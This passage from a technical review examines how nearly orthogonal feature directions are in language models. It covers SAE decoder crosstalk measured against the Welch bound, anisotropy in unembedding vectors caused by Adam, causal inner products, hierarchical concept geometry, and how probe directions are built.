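In the example, the best readout of (0, 1) has no crosstalk. The two copies of (1, 0) each have a crosstalk of 1, because no readout can distinguish them.

Adding up the crosstalk over all features and dividing by the smallest total that the Welch bound allows gives the ratio that Borobia and colleagues report:

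$$R = \frac{d}{n(n-d)}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{h_i} - n\right)$$

$R$ equals 1 when every leverage is $d/n$ and is larger otherwise, so its excess over 1 measures how unevenly the features share the space. For the three vectors in the plane, the reciprocals of the leverages add up to 5, so $R$ is 4/3.

An even split doesn't guarantee that features can be distinguished. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a dictionary made of several copies of the same orthogonal set. Every leverage is equal, so $R$ is exactly 1, yet no readout of any kind can distinguish a feature from its copies. A search for the largest cosine similarities would find near-duplicates that $R$ can miss.

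### Results for 40 released matrices

Borobia and colleagues applied this measure to 40 published matrices. The abstract and detailed results show that only 24 of these are SAE decoders, although the introduction describes all 40 that way. The other 16 are the output weight matrices of the MLP layers in LFM2.5-350M, a small language model that combines convolution and attention. Each column of such a matrix is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream. The 40 do not include ten control SAEs trained on a model with random weights.

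| Matrices | Vectors per dimension | Ratio to the floor, $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors in matching shapes (7) | 4.5 to 85 | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| SAEs on SmolLM2-135M with random weights (10) | 64 | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| SAEs on the trained SmolLM2-135M (10) | 64 | 1.0105 to 1.1351 |
| SAEs on three Qwen models (11) | 16 | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |
| SAEs on Pythia-160m (3) | 5 to 85 | 1.0674 to 1.0749 |
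| MLP output matrices of LFM2.5-350M (16) | 4.5 | 1.0083 or higher |

All 40 trained matrices allow more crosstalk, on average, than random vectors of the same shape. This is some evidence against the idea that SAEs reveal an especially efficient arrangement of directions, but most of the differences are small. The largest, at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, adds 20% to the mean-square crosstalk, or less than 10% to its typical size.

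The excess varied far more with the layer than with the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B it fell from 20% at layer 17 to 1.8% at layer 30, and in each of the three Qwen models the deepest layer studied was closest to the floor. SmolLM2 and LFM2.5 had no such pattern. For Pythia-160m, Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents at the same layer. $R$ hardly changed, although the spread of the leverages grew from 28% to 47% of their average. $R$ sums the reciprocals of the leverages, so it depends mostly on the lowest ones, and the extra spread was mostly among the high ones.

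Low leverage also limits how reliably a feature can be detected. The other vectors can reproduce a low-leverage vector as a sum with small coefficients, so some mixtures of other features resemble the feature itself. Suppose that every feature is either fully on or off and that at most $s$ are on. Borobia and colleagues proved that if $h_i$ is at most ½ and

$$h_i \le \frac{(s-1)^2}{(n-1)+(s-1)^2}$$

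then no threshold on any linear score detects feature $i$ correctly on every input. For 32,768 vectors in 2,048 dimensions, a feature with average leverage (1/16) is certain to fail by $s = 48$, and one with half that leverage by $s = 34$. The 40 matrices reached this point with between 13 and 45 active features, which was 4 to 40 fewer than for random vectors. As with the worst-case results in the previous section, the inputs that cause the failure could be extremely rare in practice. The limit also comes from the same leverages as $R$, so it isn't independent confirmation of the excess.

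Dead latents could distort these results. They never activate, but their decoder vectors still change the leverage of all the others. Wide dictionaries are the most likely to contain dead latents, so the comparison of sizes in Pythia is less reliable than the other results. The measure could also distort the results by treating all features as equally active and uncorrelated. In real text, a few features are common and most are rare, and actual crosstalk depends on which ones occur together.

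The most informative comparison is between the two sets of SmolLM2 dictionaries, which EleutherAI trained with the same method, on the same text and at the same ten layers. One set used activations from the trained model, and the other used activations from a copy with random weights. The trained model's dictionary had the larger excess at every layer. The excess averaged 4.8% for the trained model and 0.6% for the random one across the ten layers. At layer 18, it was 13.5% for the trained model and 0.6% for the random one.

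Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess comes from what the model learned, not from fitting an SAE. The comparison supports this for most of the excess, though only in one small model. The random model's dictionaries were 0.4–0.65% above the floor, while random vectors of the same shape were only 0.01% above it. Fitting an SAE therefore seems to add a little unevenness on any data, and the paper's description of these dictionaries as returning to the floor is slightly too strong. The lowest value for a trained model, 1.0055 at layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B, is within the range for random weights, so it may not be evidence of anything about that layer.

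### Why raw overlaps can be much larger

The variance in Nanda's dictionary was about four times the value for random vectors, while the excesses in the table are at most 20%. These figures come from different dictionaries, but the two measures can differ this much even for a single set of vectors.

In the earlier example, 68 of 768 directions have ten times the standard deviation of the other 700, which raises the mean squared cosine to more than nine times the isotropic value. Those 68 directions hold about 91% of a typical vector's squared length, so most of the crosstalk in reading a feature along its own direction comes from them.

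The best linear readout mostly avoids those directions. Multiplying by $M^{-1}$ divides each component by how crowded its direction is, so the reading vector relies on the 700 less crowded directions. The feature's own component is small there, but so are those of the other features. Stretching every vector along some axis doesn't change the leverages, because $M$ stretches too and $M^{-1}$ cancels the effect. Only rescaling the stretched vectors to length one changes the leverages, and in the example this raises $R$ to about 1.02. The same vectors are therefore more than nine times above the floor in raw cosines but only about 2% above it under the best readout.

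In the example, this readout's cosine similarity with the feature's own direction is about 0.33, so it needs a length of about 3 to respond to the feature at the correct scale. That length amplifies any noise in the quieter directions. A small $R$ means that a readout with little crosstalk exists, but the model may not use one, and such a readout may work poorly on noisy activations.

Raw cosines are therefore sensitive to a general crowding of the dictionary into some part of the space, while $R$ is largely unaffected by it and responds to how much local crowding varies between features. A covariance-matched baseline accounts for the general crowding.

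### Encoder and decoder vectors

Each SAE latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which gives the feature's direction. The two are usually far from parallel, though they would be parallel if the best way to read a feature were along its own direction. Nanda found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between them among the more frequent latents, with a main cluster around 0.5 and possibly a smaller one near 0.75.

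O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap in SAEs trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole passage for use in search. They used an OpenAI model's embeddings of scientific paper abstracts. In an SAE with 9,216 latents for computer science papers, the mean cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.57. Each pair was parallel at the start of training, so the gap must have developed as the SAE learned.

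Both works attribute the gap between encoder and decoder vectors to interference, since the encoder vector has to avoid responding to features whose directions overlap with the one it detects. If so, the latents that overlap most with others should have the least similar encoder and decoder vectors. O'Neill and colleagues tested this and found only a slight negative correlation between a latent's encoder–decoder similarity and its largest overlap with any other latent.

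Overlap alone probably doesn't fully explain the difference. For $n$ independent random vectors in $d$ dimensions, the best reading vector has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{1 - d/n}$ with the feature's own direction. That is 0.91 for an SAE of the size that O'Neill and colleagues used, well above the 0.57 they found. When many vectors overlap at random, crosstalk comes almost equally from every direction, so turning the reading vector away from the feature's direction reduces it little. Uneven crowding can produce a much larger gap, as in the stretched example, where the cosine similarity is 0.33. Correlations between features can also widen the gap, because training on real data can turn a reading vector away from features that often occur with its own.

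Almost all the rare latents in Nanda's SAE had nearly the same encoder vector, and 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. Their decoder vectors, however, pointed in many different directions. An SAE trained from a different random start produced the same shared encoder direction, and Nanda could not work out what it meant. A reader suggested that these latents were becoming dead, and that training would push all of them towards whichever direction activates least often, which would explain the shared direction. Statistics that include such latents, which made up more than half of this dictionary, could be quite misleading.

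A cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. With encoder and decoder vectors that far apart, the cosine similarity between two decoder vectors poorly predicts how much one latent's feature affects the other latent's activation.

### How dictionary size and sparsity change the angles

Researchers choose the number of latents in an SAE, and this affects which directions it finds. In feature splitting, a single latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. O'Neill and colleagues looked for feature splitting by matching each latent in a larger SAE with its nearest neighbour in a smaller one. All three sizes of their SAE for astronomy papers had a latent for periodic signals. The larger ones added more specific latents around it, including one for the near-periodic flickering of blazars, a type of active galaxy.

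When specific latents share a general meaning, their decoder vectors are likely to share a component, which raises the overlaps within the dictionary. The model might well have a separate direction for each specific feature, in which case the overlap exists in the model itself. But it might instead have one general direction that the SAE divides among several latents. The size of the dictionary would then partly determine how many close neighbours a latent has. The flat values of $R$ in Pythia don't distinguish between these cases, because $R$ is insensitive to duplicates spread evenly over the space.

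Some latents in the same SAEs did not split, however. A latent for O-type stars appeared once at each size, with decoder similarities above 0.98 between sizes. Some apparent splits were also spurious. The largest SAE had latents for Lyman break galaxies and for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models, a family of solutions in cosmology. Their nearest neighbour in the smaller SAEs was a latent for luminous blue variables, a kind of star. These topics have little in common except their similar abbreviations, LBG, LTB and LBV. O'Neill and colleagues found no clusters in the decoder matrix as a whole, although many latents formed families that were active together.

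Feature absorption, which Korznikov and colleagues list among the known defects of SAEs, can create overlap between directions that are orthogonal in the model. Suppose a model has a unit direction $g$ for words starting with S and an orthogonal unit direction $s$ for the word "short". Whenever $s$ is present, $g$ is too. An SAE trained to activate few latents can use one fewer on "short" by giving the "short" latent the combined direction $g + s$. The general latent then stays inactive on "short" and activates only on the other S words. The decoder vector for "short" now has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $g$. If a second word's latent absorbs $g$ in the same way, the decoder vectors for the two words have a cosine similarity of 0.5, although the model's directions for those words are orthogonal.

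A sparsity setting that is too low can cause similar mixing across an entire dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also reversed the correlations in their five-feature experiment, so that the fifth feature tended not to occur with the other four. The SAE then mixed a negative multiple of the fifth feature's direction into the latents for the other four, instead of a positive one. Negative mixing may matter more in practice, because most topics in language rarely occur together. Their example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter".

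They then built a larger test with 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and an average of 11 active features. With 11 active latents, the SAE recovered all 50 directions. With 5, every latent was a mixture of features. With 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. The average absolute cosine similarity between a dictionary's decoder vectors was lowest when the number of active latents matched the true number of active features.

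The training objective itself favours mixing when too few latents are active. At 5 active latents, the SAE with mixed directions had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the number of active latents is set too low, small changes towards mixing reduce the expected error, so training will move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. The mixing can persist after the number is raised. An SAE that started with 2 active latents and ended with 11 still had many wrong directions, whereas one that started with 20 and ended with 11 recovered the true ones.

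Because the true directions were orthogonal, all of the overlap in these faulty dictionaries came from the SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents, and they found similar decoder patterns in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. If they are right, mixing probably contributes to the overlaps in released dictionaries. But researchers can't subtract this contribution, because the number of features that are truly active in a language model is unknown. Low average overlap could also become misleading evidence if researchers choose the sparsity setting that minimises it, since the result would partly reflect their selection.

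Choosing the right sparsity may also not be enough when features are in superposition. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests, all 3,200 artificial features were equally common, and the SAEs had the correct numbers of total and active latents. TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the feature directions, but three other designs recovered almost none. One of these, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 directions but still explained about two-thirds of the variance.

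### Penalised and frozen decoders

Researchers can also set the angles more directly by penalizing high cosine similarity between latents during training. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) does this, partly to reduce absorption, and reports less absorption than in ordinary SAEs and about equal performance on most other tests. The decoder vectors of such an SAE are closer to orthogonal because the training objective rewards this, so their angles are not evidence that the model keeps its own features nearly orthogonal. The comparable performance also suggests that activations don't determine the angles very tightly, since dictionaries with quite different overlaps can describe the same activations about equally well.

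Korznikov and colleagues went further in 2026 by preventing parts of the SAE from learning. One version kept every decoder vector at its random starting value, so the angles between decoder vectors were random. Another let each vector move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above. They also tried freezing the encoder instead. They trained these versions and ordinary SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them on common tests.

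| Test | With random constraints | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are small, and the constrained version did slightly better on targeted edits. An SAE can therefore do well on these tests without learning the model's feature directions. With 32 decoder vectors per dimension, there may be enough random directions near any activation for a flexible encoder to find a usable combination.

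These scores are weaker evidence about angles than they might seem. At least some of them come from the partly frozen version, and its limit of 0.8 still lets vectors move considerably. A vector can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and gain a component of 0.6 in a new direction. If two vectors start out orthogonal and both gain the same new component, their overlap becomes 0.36, which is much larger than is typical for random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues also used two kinds of random start, one isotropic and one matched to the covariance of the activations. Matching the covariance by itself produces more overlap than the isotropic baseline.

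They tried the partly frozen version because they had noticed that decoder vectors in ordinary SAEs stay near their random starting values, while the reconstruction error falls quickly and then levels off. They suggest that SAEs reduce the error through many small adjustments without changing what most latents represent. If so, the angles between trained decoder vectors are close to chance partly because the vectors started out random and didn't move far. Nearly orthogonal decoder vectors would then be weak evidence that the model's own feature directions are nearly orthogonal.

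### How much of the excess belongs to the model

The excess over chance is more informative than the near-orthogonality itself. A dictionary could have chance-level angles just because its vectors started out random, but a departure from those angles needs another cause. In SmolLM2, that cause is mainly structure the model acquired in training, since the same SAE method produced very little excess on random versions of the model.

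However, the comparison can't distinguish between two ways that learned structure could produce the excess. The model's feature directions might themselves be unevenly crowded. Or they might be orthogonal or randomly spread out, and the SAE might mix them because the features occur together. Absorption and the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe both depend on correlations between features. A model with random weights still processes real text, so its activations contain some correlations, but it lacks learned features and the correlations among them. An SAE trained on its activations could therefore have much less to mix. Either explanation would account for the random model's low excess.

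The 16 MLP matrices from LFM2.5 offer some support for real crowding, because no SAE was involved. All of them were also above the random baseline, for example by 6% at layer 4. But a neuron often responds to several unrelated features, so the vector it adds to the residual stream isn't necessarily a feature direction. The matrices therefore show that trained weights use the space unevenly, but not that features do.

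A better control would train an SAE on artificial activations generated from random directions, which removes the overlap but keeps the feature frequencies and correlations of a trained model's dictionary. If the resulting decoder vectors had the same excess overlap as those of the real dictionary, mixing by the SAE would be enough to explain it. A much smaller excess would suggest that the excess in the real dictionary comes from the model. Without such a test, it seems most likely that decoder angles overstate the overlap between a model's features, since splitting, absorption and too low a sparsity setting can all add to it.

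## Measured angles between unembedding vectors

Unembedding vectors are the easiest directions to measure because they don't depend on a dictionary size or sparsity setting. A model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions (about 50,000 versus 768 in GPT-2 small, and 32,000 versus 4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B), so some overlap is unavoidable. The measured overlaps look roughly like those between random vectors, except that all the vectors share a component in one direction and tokens with related meanings overlap more.

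### Overlap in four model families

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the overlaps between unembedding vectors in models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They scaled each vector to length one and computed the absolute cosine similarity of every pair. The mean squared cosine fell roughly as $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. Every token's vector had a nonzero length, and the average length hardly depended on width. From this they concluded that the models represent all their tokens in superposition.

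That conclusion seems right if one treats tokens as features. But the $1/d$ scaling doesn't show that training has arranged the vectors well, because random vectors also have a mean squared cosine of $1/d$. The Welch floor is only about 1.5% below this value for GPT-2 small and 13% below it for LLaMA-2-7B. To judge the arrangement, one would need the mean squared cosine multiplied by $d$, which is 1 for random vectors. Liu and colleagues don't report this constant, and they did not fit a line to the data, which they call quite noisy.

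They also connect overlap to how well models predict text. Suppose that the final activation points exactly along the correct token's vector. The other tokens then receive scores only through their overlaps with it. If the overlaps are small, the part of the prediction loss that depends on width is roughly proportional to their squares, so it should also fall as $1/d$. To test this, they fitted the models' losses on four text datasets with

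$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

with the same $C$ and $\alpha$ for all models and a separate $L_0$ for each combination of family and dataset. The fitted exponent $\alpha$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06.

The exponent is some evidence against the idea that models represent only the most common tokens and ignore the rest. Token frequencies are roughly proportional to 1/rank. In a toy model with such frequencies and 50,000 features, doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 would reduce the loss by only about 17% if the model ignored the rare features, whereas a $1/d$ law would halve it. But wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth should account for part of the loss. Random directions would produce the same exponent, so it isn't evidence that the directions are arranged efficiently.

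Their toy model does provide such evidence. It resembles Elhage and colleagues' model, but its features have unequal frequencies, and its training can push every feature's vector towards length 1, which forces strong superposition. The more frequent features had vectors slightly longer than 1, and the mean squared cosine among them was close to the Welch floor. This match is weak evidence by itself. At a width of 39, for example, about 760 features could belong to this group, and the mean squared cosine among 760 random vectors would be only 5% above the floor.

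The variance of the absolute cosine similarities is more informative. It is zero in an ideal arrangement, where all pairs have the same value. In the toy model, the variance for frequent features was usually well below that for random vectors, although it was higher when a few features were far more common than the rest. Rare features overlapped more than random vectors would, and some were nearly parallel. Training therefore gave frequent features better-than-random angles by making the angles of rare features worse.

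Nobody seems to have run the same test properly on language models. For random vectors in high dimensions, the variance of the absolute cosines is about 0.57 times the square of their mean, regardless of width, so a much lower ratio could indicate a good arrangement. Liu and colleagues computed this variance and mean for the language models but used them only to obtain the mean squared cosines. The test would also require subtracting the average unembedding vector first, because a shared component can make the cosines nearly equal even if the vectors are not well arranged.

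### The common direction

Unembedding vectors often cluster away from the origin instead of spreading evenly around it, a property called anisotropy. Suppose that each vector has length one and consists of the same component of length $r$ plus a random remainder. The shared parts contribute $r^2$ to every inner product, so

$$\cos\theta_{ij} \approx r^2 + (1-r^2)\,z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two random vectors. In 768 dimensions, this gives:

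| Length of shared component, $r$ | Average cosine | Standard deviation | Mean squared cosine relative to random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.036 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.035 | 2.2 |
| 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.030 | 22 |
| 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 347 |

A shared component with only a fifth of each vector's length doubles the mean squared cosine. Values as large as those in the last two rows occur in trained models. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) reports the length of the average token vector divided by the average length of the vectors. In models trained with Adam, the usual optimiser, this ratio was 0.82 at 125 million parameters and 0.41 at 2.6 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the token embeddings of six recent large models and finds that those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, are about 60 times as anisotropic as those of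 the next most anisotropic model.

These results make the $1/d$ scaling harder to interpret. If the vectors share a component whose length is a fixed fraction $r$ of their own, it adds about $r^4$ to the mean squared cosine, and this amount doesn't shrink as width grows. Liu and colleagues did not subtract the average vector, so differences in the shared component across the four model families could explain some of the noise in their data.

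Yet the shared component has no effect on the model's predictions. If $\mu$ is the average unembedding vector and $h$ is the final activation, then $\mu$ adds the same amount, $\mu \cdot h$, to every token's score. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores, so this amount cancels. Two token vectors can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.67 without any harmful crosstalk between them. Subtracting $\mu$ from the unembedding vectors leaves every probability unchanged and removes the shared part of the cosines. (If the model also uses the same matrix to encode its input, that copy has to stay as it was.)

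Subtracting the average may not remove all the structure that token vectors share. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk cite Biś and colleagues, who found that token vectors are nearly isotropic around their average. But Mu and Viswanath, as summarised in *Kronecker Embeddings*, found that all word vectors shared a few further directions, which mostly reflected word frequency. A covariance-matched baseline is therefore still useful after centring.

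### How training creates the shared component

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trace the shared component to Adam. At each training step, the correct token's vector moves towards the final activation $h$, and every other token's vector moves away from it in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. Suppose there are three tokens, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.4 and 0.1. With plain gradient descent, the three vectors move by $+0.5h$, $-0.4h$ and $-0.1h$, each multiplied by the learning rate. These movements add up to zero, so the average vector doesn't change.

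Adam divides each update by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradients. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps. If Adam makes the third token's step in the example four times as large, the total becomes $-0.3h$ and the average moves by $-0.1h$. Over many steps, such shifts can accumulate into a large common component.

The experiments support this explanation. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk changed Adam so that all token vectors share one scaling factor. In the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, this reduced the ratio from 0.82 to 0.03 and slightly improved the test loss, from 3.03 to 2.97. Training the token vectors using gradient descent with momentum instead gave a ratio of 0.02. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on the most data, the change to Adam reduced the ratio only from 0.41 to 0.14. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect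 that the remaining shift comes from using the same vectors for input and output, but they did not test this.

When the shared component is large, raw cosines can be almost useless for judging which tokens are related. In the smaller model, the correlation between the cosines and human ratings of word similarity was about 0.05 with ordinary Adam and 0.57 with the modified version. Adam's treatment of rare tokens could also produce a pattern like the one in the toy model, where rare features overlap more than frequent ones, even if that pattern didn't help training.

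The shared component can still cause numerical problems. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. At high learning rates, the average vector grew and aligned with the final activations, so their dot product $\mu \cdot h$ became large. Computers round large numbers more coarsely, and the rounding errors can make training unstable. Subtracting the average from the output vectors after every step largely prevented the instability, whether or not the models shared their input and output vectors.

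### Why the model's outputs don't fix the angles

Even after centring, the angles between unembedding vectors are not determined by what the model predicts. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that one can multiply every unembedding vector $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final activation $h$ by $A^{-T}$, the inverse of its transpose. All the scores stay the same, because

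$$(A^{-T}h)\cdot(A\gamma) = h \cdot \gamma$$

For example, suppose the unembedding vectors for "queen" and "king" differ by (1, 0), and those for "roi" (French for "king") and "king" differ by (0, 1). These differences are orthogonal. Applying the matrix that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x+y, y)$ to every unembedding vector leaves the first difference unchanged and turns the second into (1, 1), so their cosine similarity becomes 0.71. If the activations also change from $(h_1, h_2)$ to $(h_1, h_2 - h_1)$, the model's predictions stay the same.

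The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it does not directly favour either of these two sets of angles. The starting weights and the optimiser may bias training towards one of them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes linear representations partly to such a bias in gradient descent.

Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product under which causally separable concepts, meaning those that can vary independently, are orthogonal. For example, a text's language and the sex of the person it describes are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English to both French and Russian at once.

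Finding such an inner product directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leads to a family of inner products with $d$ free scale factors. They set all of these to 1, which gives

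$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^T\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. This is the ordinary inner product after whitening, a transformation that gives the vectors equal variance in every direction. Multiplying the vectors by any invertible $A$ changes the covariance in a way that exactly cancels, so two models that differ only by such a matrix have the same causal inner products.

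The causal inner product also measures a kind of crosstalk. To strengthen a concept with direction $u$, Park and colleagues add a multiple of $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}u$ to the final activation. This changes the log-odds between two tokens that differ along $v$ by an amount proportional to $\langle u, v \rangle_C$. If the causal inner product is zero, strengthening one concept doesn't affect the other. Neither ordinary angles between unembedding vectors nor angles between decoder vectors measure this effect directly.

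### Concept comparisons under both inner products

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, including plurals, verb endings, capitalisation, sex and changes of language. For each concept, they averaged the differences between pairs of token vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences aligned more closely with the average of the others than differences between random word pairs did. The estimates are noisy because each word has to be a single token. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, and its token for the French word "est" also appears inside "estuary".

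Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated, and even random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only 0.016. The exceptions are more informative. The ten verb concepts overlapped with each other, as did several of the language concepts, and capitalisation overlapped with the language changes that involve different capitalisation rules.

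Park and colleagues were surprised that the ordinary inner product gave broadly similar results to the causal inner product in LLaMA-2. However, under the ordinary inner product, the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped strongly with many separable concepts. Whitening mostly removed this overlap, as one would expect if frequency accounts for much of the variance among token vectors. The English-to-French direction also had little ordinary overlap with French-to-German, although both involve French. If the languages had orthogonal vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity of these two directions would be −½. The causal inner product did show a large overlap between them.

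In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product did not reflect the concepts' meanings, but the causal inner product still did. So whether unrelated concepts look orthogonal under ordinary cosines depends on the model. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the causal inner product to concepts in several languages. It treats values near zero as evidence that concepts are approximately separable, and structured deviations from zero as evidence that they are still associated.

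Park and colleagues also added the male-to-female direction to LLaMA-2's final activations on prompts such as "Long live the". This made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but not the capitalised "King". The formula above gives these changes in log-odds from the vectors alone, whatever the prompt, so the experiment confirms the measured inner products but can't show whether the model's earlier layers add concepts to the activation in the same way.

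### Orthogonality in hierarchies of concepts

Some features shouldn't be orthogonal, because one implies the other. Everything that is a mammal is also an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that strengthening "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. If so, the vector for "mammal" should be the vector for "animal" plus an orthogonal part:

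$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" overlap because both contain the "animal" vector. If the shared and separate parts have equal lengths, the cosine similarity is ½. The orthogonal vectors are the differences between levels of the hierarchy, not the features themselves.

They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, using whitened token vectors from Gemma and LLaMA-3. Adding the difference between two broad concepts to the final activation changed the log-odds as follows (mean ± standard deviation over token pairs):

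| Direction added | Change for that contrast | Change for a contrast lower in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The average effect on the lower contrasts is close to zero, but the standard deviations are not. Adding "animal" changes the odds between a typical mammal word and a typical reptile word by about 1.2, nearly a quarter of its intended effect. This crosstalk averages out across token pairs but can still affect the model's predictions of individual tokens.

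The predicted orthogonality also appeared in Gemma-2B, where the cosine similarity between a parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to zero across the hierarchy. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening and high dimension would produce this result for almost any categories. They repeated the analysis with categories of emotions, with five nonsense categories (one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly"), and with random, untrained unembedding vectors. All three gave similar orthogonality. In the emotion categories, this held even between joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions.

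A small example shows why. Suppose that whitening has made three token vectors exactly orthogonal: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A parent category contains all three tokens, so its vector is their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). A child category contains only the first. The child minus the parent is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), which is orthogonal to the parent. This result depends only on the child's words being a subset of the parent's, not on what the words mean. Real vocabularies have too many tokens for whitening to make all their vectors orthogonal, but in high dimensions most pairs are nearly orthogonal.

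Park and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations with controls. When they replaced the parent with a random concept, the cosine similarity was far from zero. But this also follows from geometry. If two vectors are orthogonal and equally long, subtracting one from the other gives a vector whose cosine similarity with the subtracted one is −0.71. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the orthogonality remained, as in the three-token example.

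In a stronger control, each concept was estimated from an independently chosen 70% of its words, so the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine similarity stayed near zero for the real token vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. If shuffled tokens are nearly orthogonal, the 30% of the child's words missing from the parent's sample contribute nothing along the parent's direction, which would give a cosine of about −0.24 for a parent with twice as many words as the child. Real animal words left out of the estimate still have a component along the "animal" direction, which keeps the cosine near zero.

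This control therefore shows that related tokens share a direction, so their vectors overlap. Vectors for concepts with a common parent, such as "mammal" and "bird", also overlapped substantially in the real model but were nearly orthogonal after shuffling. The criticism by Golechha and colleagues seems right about the orthogonality found with complete word lists, but it doesn't explain these overlaps.

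*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't need exactly orthogonal concept directions. It uses how often words appear near each other to predict that the directions of greatest variance will separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. This pattern appeared in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from nearby words, and in the representations of large language models. On this account, the vectors of related words overlap because the words occur in similar contexts.

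## Measured angles between probe directions

Researchers can find probe directions at any layer, for any property with labelled examples, whereas unembedding vectors describe only a model's last step. Published cosine similarities between probe directions range from near 0 to above 0.9. Directions for related concepts often overlap far more than random vectors do. However, the values depend heavily on how researchers construct the directions, and some papers give no baseline.

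### Mean differences and fitted classifiers

A probe direction is usually either the mean difference $m_1 - m_0$ between activations with and without some property, or the weights $w$ of a linear classifier. If the activations in both groups have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix $S$, the best weights are, up to scale,

$$w = S^{-1}(m_1 - m_0)$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds this direction given unlimited data of this kind. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot within each group, because a difference between the averages is less informative there.

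Suppose concepts A and B have mean differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. In both datasets, the variance within each group is 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Dividing each mean difference by these variances, axis by axis, gives the classifier directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal.

Neither the angle between two concepts' mean differences nor the angle between their classifiers gives the crosstalk. If B's presence adds (2, −1) to the activation, A's classifier score rises by 1, while A's own presence raises it by 3. Crosstalk is therefore a third of the signal, even though the classifiers are orthogonal. Measuring it requires comparing one concept's classifier with the other's mean difference, which matches the distinction Garg and colleagues draw between reading and representation vectors. Papers normally compare mean differences with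 each other, or classifiers with each other.

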